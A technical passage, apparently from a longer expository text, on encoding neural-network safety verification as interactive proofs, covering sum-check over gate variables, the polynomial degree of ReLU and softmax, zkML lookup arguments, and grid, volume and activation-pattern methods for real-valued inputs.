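The individual degree now depends on how many gates read a wire. A variable $w_i$ appears once in its own check and once in the check of each gate that reads it. In the digit classifier, each pixel feeds 64 units, and if every multiplier pairs each pixel bit with 6 weight bits, 384 gates read the same bit. We can lower the degree by copying wires. A copy gate outputs its single input, and its check is $wa + (1-w)(1-a)$. With enough copies, every gate's wire has at most two readers, so its variable has individual degree at most 3. The copies don't affect the count, because each has exactly one correct value. The gates have at most $2s$ inputs in total, so $2s$ copies are enough, and the circuit at most triples in size.

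### The ReLU example again

For the earlier safe example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with the region $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, three gates are enough. Gate 1 computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$, which is 1 exactly when the output is bad. Gate 2 is NOT gate 1, which is 1 exactly when the input lies in the region, and gate 3 is the AND of the first two. The polynomial is

$$g = w_3\,(1 - w_1 - x_1x_2 + 2x_1x_2w_1)(w_1 + w_2 - 2w_1w_2)(1 - w_3 - w_1w_2 + 2w_1w_2w_3).$$

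Its sum has 32 terms instead of 4. The inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) all have the trace $w = (0, 1, 0)$, and (1, 1) has the trace $(1, 0, 0)$. In both traces $w_3$ is 0, so the sum is 0 and the network is safe.

A false trace can't create a violation. For example, on the input (1, 1), the string $w = (1, 1, 1)$ represents a bad output and an input in the region. Gate 1 passes its check, but the check for gate 2 gives $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, so the whole term is zero. A false trace also can't hide a violation, because the sum always includes the term for the true trace.

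The verifier can evaluate $g$ at any point directly from the formula. At $x = (5, 7)$ and $w = (2, 3, 4)$ in $F_{101}$, the three checks come to 3, $-7$ and 39. Multiplying them by $w_3 = 4$ gives $-3276$, which is 57 modulo 101. The largest individual degree of $g$ is 3, in $w_1$, because $w_1$ appears in all three checks.

### How this avoids the trap

The gate variables also provide a way to use the multilinear extension after all. Suppose each input bit feeds only one gate, which may be a copy gate. Then every $x_i$ has degree 1 in $g$. If we sum $g$ over the gate variables alone, we get a polynomial in $x$ that has degree at most 1 in each variable and agrees with $V$ on every bit string. Only the multilinear extension does that, so

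$$\sum_{w} g(x, w) = W(x)$$

for every point $x$ of the field, including those that aren't bit strings. In the example without the region condition, the only gate is gate 1 and $g$ is $w_1(1 - w_1 - x_1x_2 + 2x_1x_2w_1)$. Summing over $w_1 = 0$ and $w_1 = 1$ gives $x_1x_2$, as it should.

This simplifies the zero-check, which shows that $W$ is 0 at a random point $z$. The verifier can substitute $z$ for the $x$ variables and run sum-check over only the gate variables, with 0 as the claimed sum. The prover has to justify the claim that $W(z) = 0$, so the verifier never computes $W(z)$, which would be as hard as counting. It only evaluates $g$ once, at the end.

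These steps are all textbook material, so applying the reductions to a quantized network takes no new theorem. Giving each gate its own variable is known in logic as the Tseitin transformation, and Katz translates AND, OR and NOT into polynomials in the same way to prove that every #P count has an interactive proof. Only the translation by Marzari and colleagues is specific to networks. It goes in the opposite direction, from formulas to networks, so a general encoding can't make the counting itself easy.

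### How many gates a network needs

Most of the circuit's gates are used for multiplication. Multiplying two $q$-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes $q^2$ AND gates to form the one-bit products and a little under $q^2$ full adders, of about five gates each, to add them up. A network with $M$ multiplications therefore needs about $5Mq^2$ to $10Mq^2$ gates, including those for the additions between products.

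The digit classifier of Henzinger and colleagues has 52,650 parameters, of which 106 are biases, so one run takes 52,544 multiplications. Multiplying two of its 6-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 36 AND gates and 30 full adders, or about 186 gates. The running total must be wide enough not to overflow, and Henzinger and colleagues give the safe width for $m$ products of $k$-bit numbers as $2k + \log_2 m + 1$ bits, which is 23 bits for 784 inputs. Adding a product to the total then takes about 115 more gates, so the circuit has roughly 16 million gates. Clamping 106 units, testing 784 pixels and comparing ten scores add very few.

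Including wire copies, there are at most about 48 million variables, which still keeps the soundness error below one in $10^{29}$ for a 128-bit prime. Circuit size depends more strongly on precision than on the number of weights, because doubling the bits per number roughly quadruples the number of gates in a multiplication. At 32 bits, the same network's multipliers would need about 32 times as many gates.

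The estimate is pessimistic in treating the weights as unknown. They are fixed, so each AND gate with a weight bit as input reduces to a wire or a constant 0, and the adders for the zero bits disappear. Henzinger and colleagues also reuse products. If the same input is multiplied by 3 and by 6, the second product is the first shifted by one bit, which needs no extra gates. Reuse hardly helped their solver, which settled 318 instances with it and 316 without, but in a sum over gate variables, each gate removed also removes a variable.

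Knowing the region also helps. Henzinger and colleagues compute an interval for each unit that contains all its values over the region, then narrow the registers and remove the parts of the clamp that can never act. Without the simplified clamps, their solver settled only 88 instances. The same trimming would shrink the circuit for $V$. The trimmed circuit may give wrong values outside the region, but this is harmless because the region test makes $V$ equal to 0 there. But the verifier must compute or check the intervals itself, since a wrong interval could remove the gates that detect a violation.

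A verifier that reads the network can easily handle a circuit of this size. The honest prover has far more work, because 6 bits per pixel gives $2^{4704}$ possible inputs, and the textbook prover goes through a table of all of them.

### When the bit width is part of the question

So far the number of bits has been fixed. Complexity theory also considers problems that give the network's weights as exact fractions and state separately how many bits the arithmetic uses. The simple sum then no longer works, because a short problem description can specify very wide numbers. For example, a width of $2^{100}$ bits takes only 101 binary digits to write.

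Henzinger and colleagues used this to prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. They write conditions on the output as bit-vector formulas, which can apply AND, OR and NOT to numbers bit by bit and test whether two numbers are equal. The proof translates any formula built from "for all" and "there exists" into a network, and uses the bits of one wide number to handle all cases at once.

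For the formula "for every bit $x$ there is a bit $y$ that differs from it", the network represents $x$ by the two-bit number 01, with one position for each value of $x$. An input supplies the two bits for $y$, one for each case. If they are 10, the bitwise XOR of the two numbers is 11, so $y$ differs from $x$ in both cases and the formula is true. Reversing the order gives "there is a bit $y$ that differs from every bit $x$". Here $y$ may not depend on $x$, so the network copies a single input bit into both positions, giving 00 or 11. The XOR is then 01 or 10, never 11, so the formula is false. With 100 "for all" variables, the same construction uses numbers of $2^{100}$ bits.

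Verifying ReLU networks over the real numbers, with linear conditions on inputs and outputs, is only NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues therefore concluded that quantization makes verification harder, and offered this as part of the reason why tools for quantized networks lagged behind. In May 2026, Alsmann and colleagues disputed that reading. They attribute the jump from NP to PSPACE to the richer language for stating conditions and not to quantization. Their results on whether a violation exists fit into a small table:

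| Source of the bit width | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the stored network | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate input, fixed-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate input, floating-point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate input, floating-point with any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

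In the table, only the combination of bit-vector conditions and a separate width leads to PSPACE, so neither explanation is enough on its own. However, the proof for linear conditions with a separate width is the least detailed. It relies on a theorem that guarantees short solutions to exact linear programs, but those solutions may not exist for a network that rounds. For example, $3x = 1$ has the short solution 1/3, which no binary fixed-point number equals.

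The top row covers a network already stored at its working precision, such as an 8-bit network on a phone. The input length and the size of the circuit for $V$ are then both polynomial in the size of the network's description, so the encoding with gate variables works. It works for both bit-vector and linear conditions, because both become small circuits.

When the bit width is given as a separate number written in binary, the circuit can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem. At a width of $2^{100}$, a single input number has more bits than the verifier could read, and sum-check would need at least one round for each gate. The encoding is still correct, but no polynomial-time verifier could use it.

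An interactive proof still exists for fixed-point numbers, because the problem is in PSPACE. Alsmann and colleagues show this with a machine that reads all the numbers in parallel, one bit position at a time, starting from the least significant. It must store the carries, the rounding decisions and which units are active, in memory that grows only with the logarithm of the width. The network has a violation exactly when some sequence of bits leads the machine from its start state to an accepting state.

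The sequence may be exponentially long, but a short formula can describe it. A path of length $2^m$ connects two states exactly when there is a midpoint such that, for both halves, a path of length $2^{m-1}$ exists. Repeating this step $m$ times produces a formula that alternates "there exists" and "for all", and Shamir's protocol can prove such a formula true or false. A safety proof shows that the formula is false. The formula no longer translates into a plain sum of $V$ over the inputs, because the "for all" steps become products.

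Floating-point numbers with unlimited exponents may be out of reach even for this method. Before adding two of them, a computer has to shift one until their exponents match, and the machine would have to store as many bits as the length of the shift. The best known upper bound is NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose yes answers have exponentially long certificates and can be verified with two separate provers. The provers could convince a verifier that such a network has a violation, but it is not known whether they could always convince it that there is none. Czerner and colleagues add that in practice a verifier can't check that two provers are independent.

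## Why do ReLU and softmax cause trouble for polynomials?

Most of the digit classifier's 16 million gates do arithmetic that would take a single step in a finite field. If a variable could hold a whole number instead of one bit, each product of a weight and an input would be one multiplication in $F_p$, and the adders would be unnecessary. But ReLU, which takes very few gates when numbers are stored as bits, would then become a polynomial of very high degree.

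### Bits or field elements

Computers usually store signed numbers in two's complement, where the leading bit $s$ is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for all others. To apply ReLU, we set the leading bit to 0 and replace every other bit $b$ by $(1-s)b$. For example, 0101 (the number 5) has $s = 0$ and stays the same, while 1101 (the number −3) has $s = 1$ and becomes 0000.

Addition is the expensive part. The last bit of a sum of $m$ numbers is the XOR of their last bits $a_1, \dots, a_m$, which as a polynomial is

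$$\frac12\Big(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m}(1 - 2a_i)\Big).$$

This contains the product of all $m$ bits. The higher bits also depend on carries, and a carry can run through the whole number, as in 0111 + 0001 = 1000, where every bit changes. Giving each gate its own variable keeps the degree low, but each multiplication then needs about 300 gates.

With field elements, a unit's total is $\sum_j w_{ij}x_j + b_i$, a polynomial of degree 1, because the weights are constants. A whole layer is a matrix product $Z = WY$, where each column of $Y$ holds the values that one input sends into the layer. Sum-check handles such products well. If a tilde marks the multilinear extension of a matrix, with row and column numbers written in bits, then

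$$\tilde Z(q, r) = \sum_{j \in \{0,1\}^{\log n}} \tilde W(q, j)\,\tilde Y(j, r)$$

for any points $q$ and $r$, where $n$ is the number of units feeding into the layer. A layer with 64 inputs needs only six rounds. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), in *SafetyNets*, used this identity to let a client check that a cloud server had run a network correctly, and the proof added less than 5 percent to the server's work. Their sum runs over the units of one layer, for inputs that the client has already chosen, and not over a region.

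### The degree of ReLU

Suppose a polynomial $r$ over $F_p$ equals ReLU on every whole number from $-N$ to $N$, where $p > 2N$ and $-k$ stands for $p - k$. Then $r$ is 0 at the $N+1$ different points $-N, \dots, -1, 0$. It isn't the zero polynomial, because $r(1) = 1$. A nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots, so the degree of $r$ is at least $N+1$.

We can't do much better or much worse than this bound. A polynomial of degree at most $2N$ can take any prescribed values at $2N+1$ points, so degree $2N$ is always enough. For $N = 2$ the result is

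$$r(t) = \frac{t}{2} + \frac{7t^2}{12} - \frac{t^4}{12}.$$

In practice $N$ is large. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units in six layers of 50. Suppose a quantized version multiplies 8-bit values between 0 and 255 by signed 8-bit weights. Each product can have a magnitude of up to 32,640, so a sum of 50 can reach about 1.6 million in either direction. Storing that sum takes a signed 22-bit register, which holds the numbers from $-2^{21}$ to $2^{21}-1$. A polynomial that equals ReLU on all of these numbers has degree above two million. The degree stays above two million even if the result is rounded back to 8 bits, because the rounded function is still 0 on every negative number without being 0 everywhere.

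When we substitute each layer's polynomial into the next, the degrees multiply. Six layers give a degree of about $(2^{21})^6 = 2^{126}$, unless the leading terms cancel. With five 8-bit inputs (40 bits) and a 128-bit prime, the bound $nd/p$ on the soundness error is at least 10, so it guarantees nothing. The prover would also have to send about $2^{126}$ coefficients in a round. We could replace each power of an input bit by the bit itself, but that gives the multilinear extension again, which the verifier can't evaluate.

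Testing whether a field element is zero requires an even higher degree. A polynomial that is 1 at 0 and 0 at every other element of $F_p$ has $p-1$ roots, so its degree is at least $p-1$. The polynomial $1 - t^{p-1}$ has this degree and works because $t^{p-1} = 1$ for every nonzero $t$ (Fermat's little theorem). For a 128-bit prime, the verifier could evaluate it with a few hundred multiplications by repeated squaring, but the prover's message would have about $10^{38}$ coefficients.

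The zero test matters because each gate's check must be 0 on every wrong value of its wire. A bit has only one wrong value, but a field element has $p-1$, so its check polynomial needs a root at each of them.

### Replacing ReLU by a polynomial

Ghodsi and colleagues avoided ReLU by changing the network. Their units square their input, and their networks add neighbouring values together instead of keeping the largest. They trained networks of three and four layers this way and reached 99.4 percent accuracy on MNIST and 75.22 percent on TIMIT, a speech recognition dataset. Six nested squaring layers have degree $2^6 = 64$ instead of $2^{126}$. But squaring doubles the number of bits in a value, so the field has to be large enough for the biggest number that can occur. They used the prime $2^{61}-1$.

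Replacing ReLU with squaring solves only part of the problem for a safety proof. A proof about a squaring network doesn't apply to a ReLU network already deployed. The violation indicator also has to compare the final scores, and a comparison is another step function. If every score from 0 to a million is acceptable and higher ones are bad, a polynomial that picks out the bad scores must be zero at every acceptable one, so it has more than a million roots, however simple the network is. Ghodsi and colleagues didn't face this difficulty because their client receives the scores of one run and compares them itself.

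Another possibility is to keep the network and approximate ReLU with a polynomial. Sergei Bernstein found in 1914 that the smallest error any polynomial of degree $n$ can achieve in approximating $|t|$ on the interval from −1 to 1 is about $0.28/n$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = (t + |t|)/2$, its best error is half of that. The error falls slowly because ReLU has a kink at 0, and polynomials approximate smooth functions better. Staying within half a unit of ReLU across the 22-bit range would still take a degree of about 590,000.

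The exponential function has no kink, and the error of its best polynomial approximation shrinks by a growing factor with each extra degree. On the interval from −8 to 0, a polynomial of degree 10 can approximate it to within about 0.000003. For ReLU, the best error at that degree is about 0.056 on an interval of the same length centred on 0.

Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, measured what this difference means for whole networks. They run networks on encrypted data, under a scheme that allows little more than additions and multiplications, so they too need polynomial activations. For each network they compute a certified error, which is a proven bound on how far the polynomial version can be from the original on any permitted input. They compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape:

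| Network | Degree per layer | Certified error, ReLU | Certified error, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit data (HELOC), 2 hidden layers | 27 | 0.75 | 0.0000038 |
| MNIST digits, 4 hidden layers | 119 | 2.93 | 0.00031 |
| MNIST digits, 6 hidden layers | 119 | 9.34 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR10 photographs, larger network | 247 | 111 | 18.6 |

The outputs of the CIFAR10 networks mostly lie between −15 and 20, so neither bound in the last row is useful. The real errors are probably far smaller, since the polynomial version of the ReLU network in that row classifies as accurately as the original. But a safety proof must rely on the proven bound, so the proof carries over to the original network only if the property holds by a margin larger than that bound.

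Polynomials also go badly wrong outside the range they were fitted for, which engineers usually estimate from sample data. When Kern and colleagues fitted a digit network on MNIST and ran it on USPS, another standard digit collection, 5.18 percent of the images pushed some unit out of its range. On the larger CIFAR10 network, they searched for small rotations and slight noise that would do the same, and found them for 46.7 percent of the images. Where they tested the consequences, every such input corrupted the encrypted result. Using ranges computed by α-CROWN, a relative of the verification tool α,β-CROWN, removed the problem. The safe version of this approach therefore starts by running a verification tool over the whole region, before building any polynomials.

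Nesting the approximations gives a polynomial of degree $27^2 = 729$ for the credit network, which sum-check could handle. For the smaller digit network, the degree is $119^4$, about 200 million. The final comparison would still need its own polynomial.

### Taking softmax apart

Softmax turns scores $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into the probabilities

$$\frac{\exp(z_i)}{\exp(z_1) + \dots + \exp(z_k)}.$$

The exponential is easy to approximate on a short interval, so most of the difficulty lies in keeping the interval short and in the division.

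A classifier often doesn't need its final softmax. The exponential is an increasing function, and all the probabilities share one denominator, so the largest score always gets the largest probability. A robustness property, which only says that the label doesn't change, can therefore be stated by comparing the scores directly. In the protocol of Ghodsi and colleagues, the server proves that the scores are correct and the client computes the softmax itself. A condition on the scores can sometimes replace a probability threshold too. With two classes, the first has a probability above 0.9 exactly when its score is more than $\ln 9$, about 2.2, above the other. This doesn't work with ten classes, because the probability depends on all ten scores.

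Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also use softmax in their middle layers. Each attention layer uses it to calculate how much weight to give each earlier word, and later layers use the result. Proof systems for these models therefore have to encode softmax, and they usually do so in three steps.

They first subtract the largest score $M$ from every score. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it divides the numerator and the denominator by the same number, $\exp(M)$. The exponents are now 0 or negative, so every exponential lies between 0 and 1. The proof must establish that $M$ is the largest score. A much larger $M$ would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but with rounding it would turn every exponential into 0.

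The exponentials then come from tables. A table with one row for every possible exponent can get very long, but the rule $\exp(a+b) = \exp(a)\exp(b)$ lets us look up one digit at a time. For example,

$$\exp(-4.37) = \exp(-4)\cdot\exp(-0.3)\cdot\exp(-0.07),$$

so three tables of ten rows can replace one of a thousand. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use tables of this kind. A product of three table values and a random weight gives their softmax check degree 4, the highest in their protocol.

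The last step is the division. To show that $a$ divided by $b$ is $q$, the prover supplies $q$ and a remainder $r$, and the verifier checks that $a = bq + r$ and that $r$ lies between 0 and $b-1$. Both $q$ and $r$ need range checks, since every division in a field comes out exactly. In $F_{101}$, 3 times 36 is 7, so without range checks a prover could claim that 7 divided by 3 is 36. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) also verifies the softmax division by a multiplication, while *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) scales the denominator to a 16-bit number, looks up its reciprocal in a table and multiplies by it.

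### Lookup arguments

A proof about a single run can handle both matrix products and activation functions efficiently. The prover commits to the whole trace, with one field element for each value, and sum-check verifies the matrix products. For activation functions, the prover uses a lookup argument, which shows that each input-output pair appears as a row in a public table. This works the same way whatever the function's shape. ReLU on 22-bit numbers, which needs a polynomial of degree over two million, takes one lookup in a table of about four million rows.

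Sum-check remains useful for the rest of the network. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies from 2017 to 2025 and observe that many systems build on it because neural networks have layers. Both Solberg and Liang and colleagues combine it with a lookup argument called LogUp, which turns membership in a table into an equation between sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 5, and the prover has committed to the values 2, 2 and 5. Then

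$$\frac{1}{Z-2} + \frac{1}{Z-2} + \frac{1}{Z-5} = \frac{0}{Z-1} + \frac{2}{Z-2} + \frac{1}{Z-5}.$$

The left side has one fraction for each committed value. The right side has one for each row of the table, with a numerator that counts how often the row occurs. The prover commits to these numerators too. If one of the committed values were 7, which is not in the table, the left side would contain $1/(Z-7)$, and no choice of numerators could make the right side equal to the left. The verifier picks a random $Z$ after the prover has committed, and sum-check confirms that the two sides are equal at that $Z$. To handle pairs, the verifier first draws a random $\beta$ and combines each input $t$ and output $y$ into one number, $t + \beta y$.

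Solberg points out that there must be fewer than $p$ lookups. If a prover used the same false value $p$ times, its fractions would add up to $p/(Z-a)$, which is 0 in the field. His system uses a 31-bit prime to make the arithmetic fast, but a run of the language model Qwen2.5-32B on 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) involves about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times the size of the field. He therefore splits the lookups into batches of at most $2^{30}$, each with its own row counts. All the fixed tables together form one table of $2^{26}$ rows, about 67 million. The exponential takes up $2^{23}$ of these rows, which cover only the cases where $M$ is at least as large as the score, so a value of $M$ that is too small fails the lookup.

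The proof for this run takes 398 seconds on a single graphics processor, and a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg proves the run of an integer version of the model, which he defines down to the last bit. This version has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions, so the proof covers a close approximation of the original model.

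Liang and colleagues prove how well a committed language model scores on test sequences that an auditor chooses after the commitment. They report 41 to 59 seconds of proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, on sequences of 512 tokens. They timed each type of operation separately on synthetic data and added the times to get these totals. Softmax takes 56 to 64 percent of the time for the smaller models. The large matrix products outside attention take only 4 to 6 seconds. The auditor can choose sequences that test for unsafe behaviour, but the proof covers only those sequences.

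Tables can be accurate as well as efficient. Wang uses tables with 65,536 rows, and the resulting softmax probabilities are off by 0.0000072 on average. This error comes from rounding in the table, so a quantized network that uses the same table has no error.

### Why a lookup does not fit inside a count

A lookup argument shows that one committed trace is correct, but a count of violations has no committed trace, so the polynomial $g$ itself has to rule out every incorrect trace.

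To put the LogUp equation into $g$, we would need a factor that is 1 when the equation's two sides are equal and 0 when they differ. The two sides are equal on the true trace. On a wrong trace they almost always differ, and the difference could be any of the $p-1$ nonzero field elements, so the factor has to be the zero test, which has degree $p-1$.

The same problem affects the simpler combination of bits and field elements. To prove a single run, the prover can split a unit's total into bits $b_0, b_1, \dots$, use the sign bit to compute ReLU, and show that

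$$\sum_i 2^i b_i - \sum_j w_{ij}x_j - b_i' = 0,$$

where $b_i'$ is the unit's bias and the leading bit carries a negative weight. This equation has degree 1 and involves no carries. In a proof about one trace the verifier only has to see that the left side is 0, but a count has to give weight zero to every wrong choice of bits, and there are about four million of those for a 22-bit total.

Even if testing for zero took no work, the lookup argument would still fail here because its guarantee is only probabilistic. A wrong trace has a tiny chance of satisfying the equation at a random $Z$. This is harmless if the prover had to commit to one trace before seeing $Z$, but a count includes all the wrong traces. If a trace has 1,000 bits, there are nearly $2^{1000}$ wrong ones for each input, and with a 128-bit field we should expect roughly $2^{872}$ of them to satisfy the equation. Each of these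 that ended in a bad output would add a false violation to the count.

A lookup argument could support a safety proof if the prover committed to the traces of all inputs in the region. The lookups would show that every trace is correct, and a zero-check would show that each one ends in $V(x) = 0$. For the 6-bit digit classifier, the prover could have to commit to as many as $2^{4704}$ traces.

Small tables can also enter the count as polynomials in bits. Each output bit of a table is a function of the input bits, so it has a multilinear extension $f$. The factor $wf + (1-w)(1-f)$ then checks the variable $w$ for that output bit, as for an ordinary gate. The verifier can evaluate $f$ at any point by going through the table once, which takes about 65,000 steps for a 16-bit input. Splitting the exponent into two 8-bit digits reduces this to about 256 steps per digit, plus a multiplier circuit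 to combine the results. A quantized softmax over ten classes therefore adds little to the circuit. But each lookup needs a separate evaluation at its own random point, so 700 billion lookups would take the verifier well over $10^{14}$ steps.

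## What happens when the inputs are real numbers?

A photograph with 8 bits per pixel is a string of bits, so the sums described so far apply to it exactly. But the inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, and its safety properties cover every real number in a range. Such a range contains infinitely many points, but sum-check can only handle finitely many terms. We could count violating inputs on a grid, measure the volume of the violating set, or count activation patterns instead of inputs.

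### Counting on a grid

Consider a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and three ReLU units:

$$f(x) = 1000\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.499) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.500) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.501)\big].$$

An output of 1/2 or more is a violation. The output is 0 up to $x = 0.499$, climbs steeply to 1 at $x = 0.5$, drops back to 0 at $x = 0.501$ and stays there, so every input from 0.4995 to 0.5005 causes a violation.

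On an 8-bit grid, $x$ takes the values $k/255$ for $k$ from 0 to 255. The whole peak fits between two neighbouring points, 127/255 (about 0.498) and 128/255 (about 0.502). The output is 0 at all 256 grid points, so the count of violations is 0. An honest prover could convince a verifier of this correct count, but the network is unsafe.

A finer grid does not always help. With 9 bits, two grid points land near the foot of the peak, where the output is about 0.02, and the count is still 0. With 10 bits, the count is 2. A grid with a step of 0.01, which Marzari and colleagues use in a worked example, has only 101 points, but one of them, 0.50, happens to fall on the peak.

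To rule out such surprises we need a limit on how fast the output can change. A Lipschitz constant of a function is a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $\delta$ changes the output by at most $L\delta$. If neighbouring grid points are $s$ apart, every input lies within $s/2$ of a grid point. The margin is the distance between the network's output and the nearest bad output. So the whole continuous region is safe if, at every grid point,

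$$\text{margin} > L \cdot \frac{s}{2}.$$

In the example, $L$ is 1000 and $s$ is 1/255, so the margin would have to exceed 1.96. The margin is only 1/2 at every grid point, so the test correctly fails.

The test can also fail on a safe network. If we multiply $f$ by 0.4, the peak is only 0.4, so no output is bad, and the steepest slope is 400. At 8 bits the test requires a margin of 0.78, which is more than the 1/2 available. At 9 bits it requires 0.39, and every output at a grid point is below 0.01, which leaves a margin of at least 0.49. Checking the 9-bit grid therefore proves the property for every real $x$ from 0 to 1.

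We can easily build the margin into the sum by redefining the violation indicator to be 1 at every grid point whose output is bad or within $Ls/2$ of a bad output. If this stricter count is 0, the continuous region is safe. For the original $f$ on the 8-bit grid, the stricter count is 256 because no grid point has enough margin.

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) prove a version for classifiers with many inputs in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. The gap between two labels' scores can shrink as fast as the sum of their Lipschitz constants, so that sum replaces $L$. If the distance between two pictures is the largest change in any single pixel, every picture is within half a spacing of the grid, however many pixels it has. With the ordinary straight-line distance, a picture with $n$ pixels can be $\sqrt n$ half-spacings from the grid,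 or 28 for 784 pixels. At 8 bits per pixel, a network that is completely certain of its label at every grid point would then pass only if the two Lipschitz constants add up to 18 or less. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses the same half-spacing argument to bound the error of a grid search for a network's minimum.

The test works with any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the bounds for the separate layers is an easy way to get a crude one. For the scaled-down example this gives $400 + 800 + 400 = 1600$, four times the true slope, and the test then needs 13 bits to pass instead of 9. A tight bound is much harder to find. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks, and approximating it within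 any factor is NP-hard for three-layer ones. Wu and colleagues therefore assume that some constant exists and fix the spacing by hand, so their guarantee holds only if that spacing is small enough.

Slopes can also be very large. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) constructs networks with a single input, depth proportional to $n$, and weights of 0, ±1 and ±2, whose output can have slopes of $2^{n+1}$ or more. A grid fine enough for such a slope needs roughly $n$ bits for the input. A verifier whose work grows with the number of bits can handle this, but the grid has about $2^n$ points.

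Some networks have a violation that every grid misses. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \frac12) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\frac12 - x)$ equals $|x - \frac12|$. If an output of 0 counts as a violation, the only violation is at $x = \frac12$, and no $b$-bit grid of the form $k/(2^b-1)$ contains that point, because the denominator is odd. The Lipschitz constant is 1, and the margin at the two middle points of the grid is exactly $s/2$. The test requires a margin greater than $s/2$, so it correctly fails at every number of bits. Wu and colleagues allow equality, which is harmless only if a tie between two labels doesn't count as a violation.

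### Changing the network to fit the grid

Checking the grid points is enough to cover the whole region if the network can only receive grid points. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) adds a layer in front of the network that rounds each input to the nearest grid value. With a layer that rounds to the 8-bit grid, the network $f$ above satisfies its property, because no input can reach the peak.

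They tried this on networks like those of ACAS Xu, which they trained themselves because the original training data were not available. Their grid has 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles and 4 for each of two speeds, which makes 860,672 points. The larger of their two networks has seven hidden layers of 100 units, and running it on every point took 0.87 seconds. The outputs show whether any property of the form "every input in this region has an acceptable output" holds. For one such property, the search-based tool ReluVal took 171 seconds on the same network without the rounding layer. The rounding layer made the network about 2 percent slower to run.

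With five inputs on a coarse grid, a verifier can check every possible input itself, without a prover. Jia and Rinard recommend the method only for networks with few inputs, in applications that tolerate the rounding. This application tolerates it because the training data came from a table on the same grid, and earlier simulations had shown that looking up the nearest table entry avoids collisions well enough. The guarantee also applies only to the network with its rounding layer, so it is lost if someone removes the layer to get smoother outputs.

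### Measuring the violating set

Another way to handle infinitely many inputs is to measure the violating set. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) expresses the "number of violations" of an ACAS Xu property as the probability that a uniformly random input from the region violates it, and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on this probability. *PREMAP* (2024) checks whether the acceptable inputs make up at least a fraction $p$ of the region's volume.

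With one input, volume is length. The violations of $f$ fill an interval of length 0.001, or 0.1 percent of the region, so 256 random test points would all miss it with a probability of 77 percent. If there were five inputs and a violation required each to fall into its own interval of that length, violations would fill $10^{-15}$ of the region.

A single violating point has zero volume, so in the $|x - \frac12|$ example the property in *PREMAP* holds even for $p = 1$. This can't happen if the violation is a strict inequality, such as an output above 1/2. The network's output is continuous, so any violating input then has violating neighbours, and together they have positive volume, provided the region has no flat parts. A volume of exactly zero would then prove safety, but an upper bound of $10^{-15}$ would not.

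Small violating sets occur in practice. The method in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) searches for boxes of inputs that are, with high probability, almost entirely safe. For one network it returned 252 boxes. An exact counter then found violations in two of them, each covering less than 0.05 percent of its box. These two boxes met the method's guarantee, but they would fail a property that requires every input to be safe.

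*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) defends the weaker claim by arguing that most applications accept some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below a threshold. That is reasonable for random faults if the probabilities reflect the inputs the network will receive in use. A uniform distribution over the region may not reflect them, since aircraft don't approach each other at uniformly random angles and speeds. The weaker claim also offers little protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

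### Counting activation patterns

The structure of ReLU networks makes an exact finite sum possible. Each ReLU unit is either active, passing its total on unchanged, or outputs zero. An activation pattern is a string with one bit for each unit, 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it outputs zero. Fixing the pattern determines which of the two each unit does, so the whole network becomes a linear function.

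The pattern also requires each active unit to have a total of at least 0 and each inactive unit to have a total of at most 0. Because the network is now linear, these conditions are linear inequalities in the inputs. If the safety property uses only linear conditions, the conditions for the region and the bad outputs are too. Together they form a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers. Algorithms can decide in polynomial time whether such a system has a solution.

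The network $f$ has three ReLU units and so eight patterns. Four of them can occur:

| Pattern | Inputs | Output | Violating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 to 0.499 | 0 | none |
| 100 | 0.499 to 0.5 | $1000(x - 0.499)$ | 0.4995 to 0.5 |
| 110 | 0.5 to 0.501 | $1000(0.501 - x)$ | 0.5 to 0.5005 |
| 111 | 0.501 to 1 | 0 | none |

The other four patterns are contradictory. For example, 010 would require both $x \le 0.499$ and $x \ge 0.5$. So the linear program has a violating solution for 2 of the 8 patterns, and this count detects the peak that the 8-bit grid missed.

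Now let $U(a)$ be 1 if the linear program for pattern $a$ has a violating solution, and 0 otherwise. For a network with $k$ ReLU units,

$$\sum_{a \in \{0,1\}^k} U(a) = 0 \quad\text{exactly when no real input in the region is a violation.}$$

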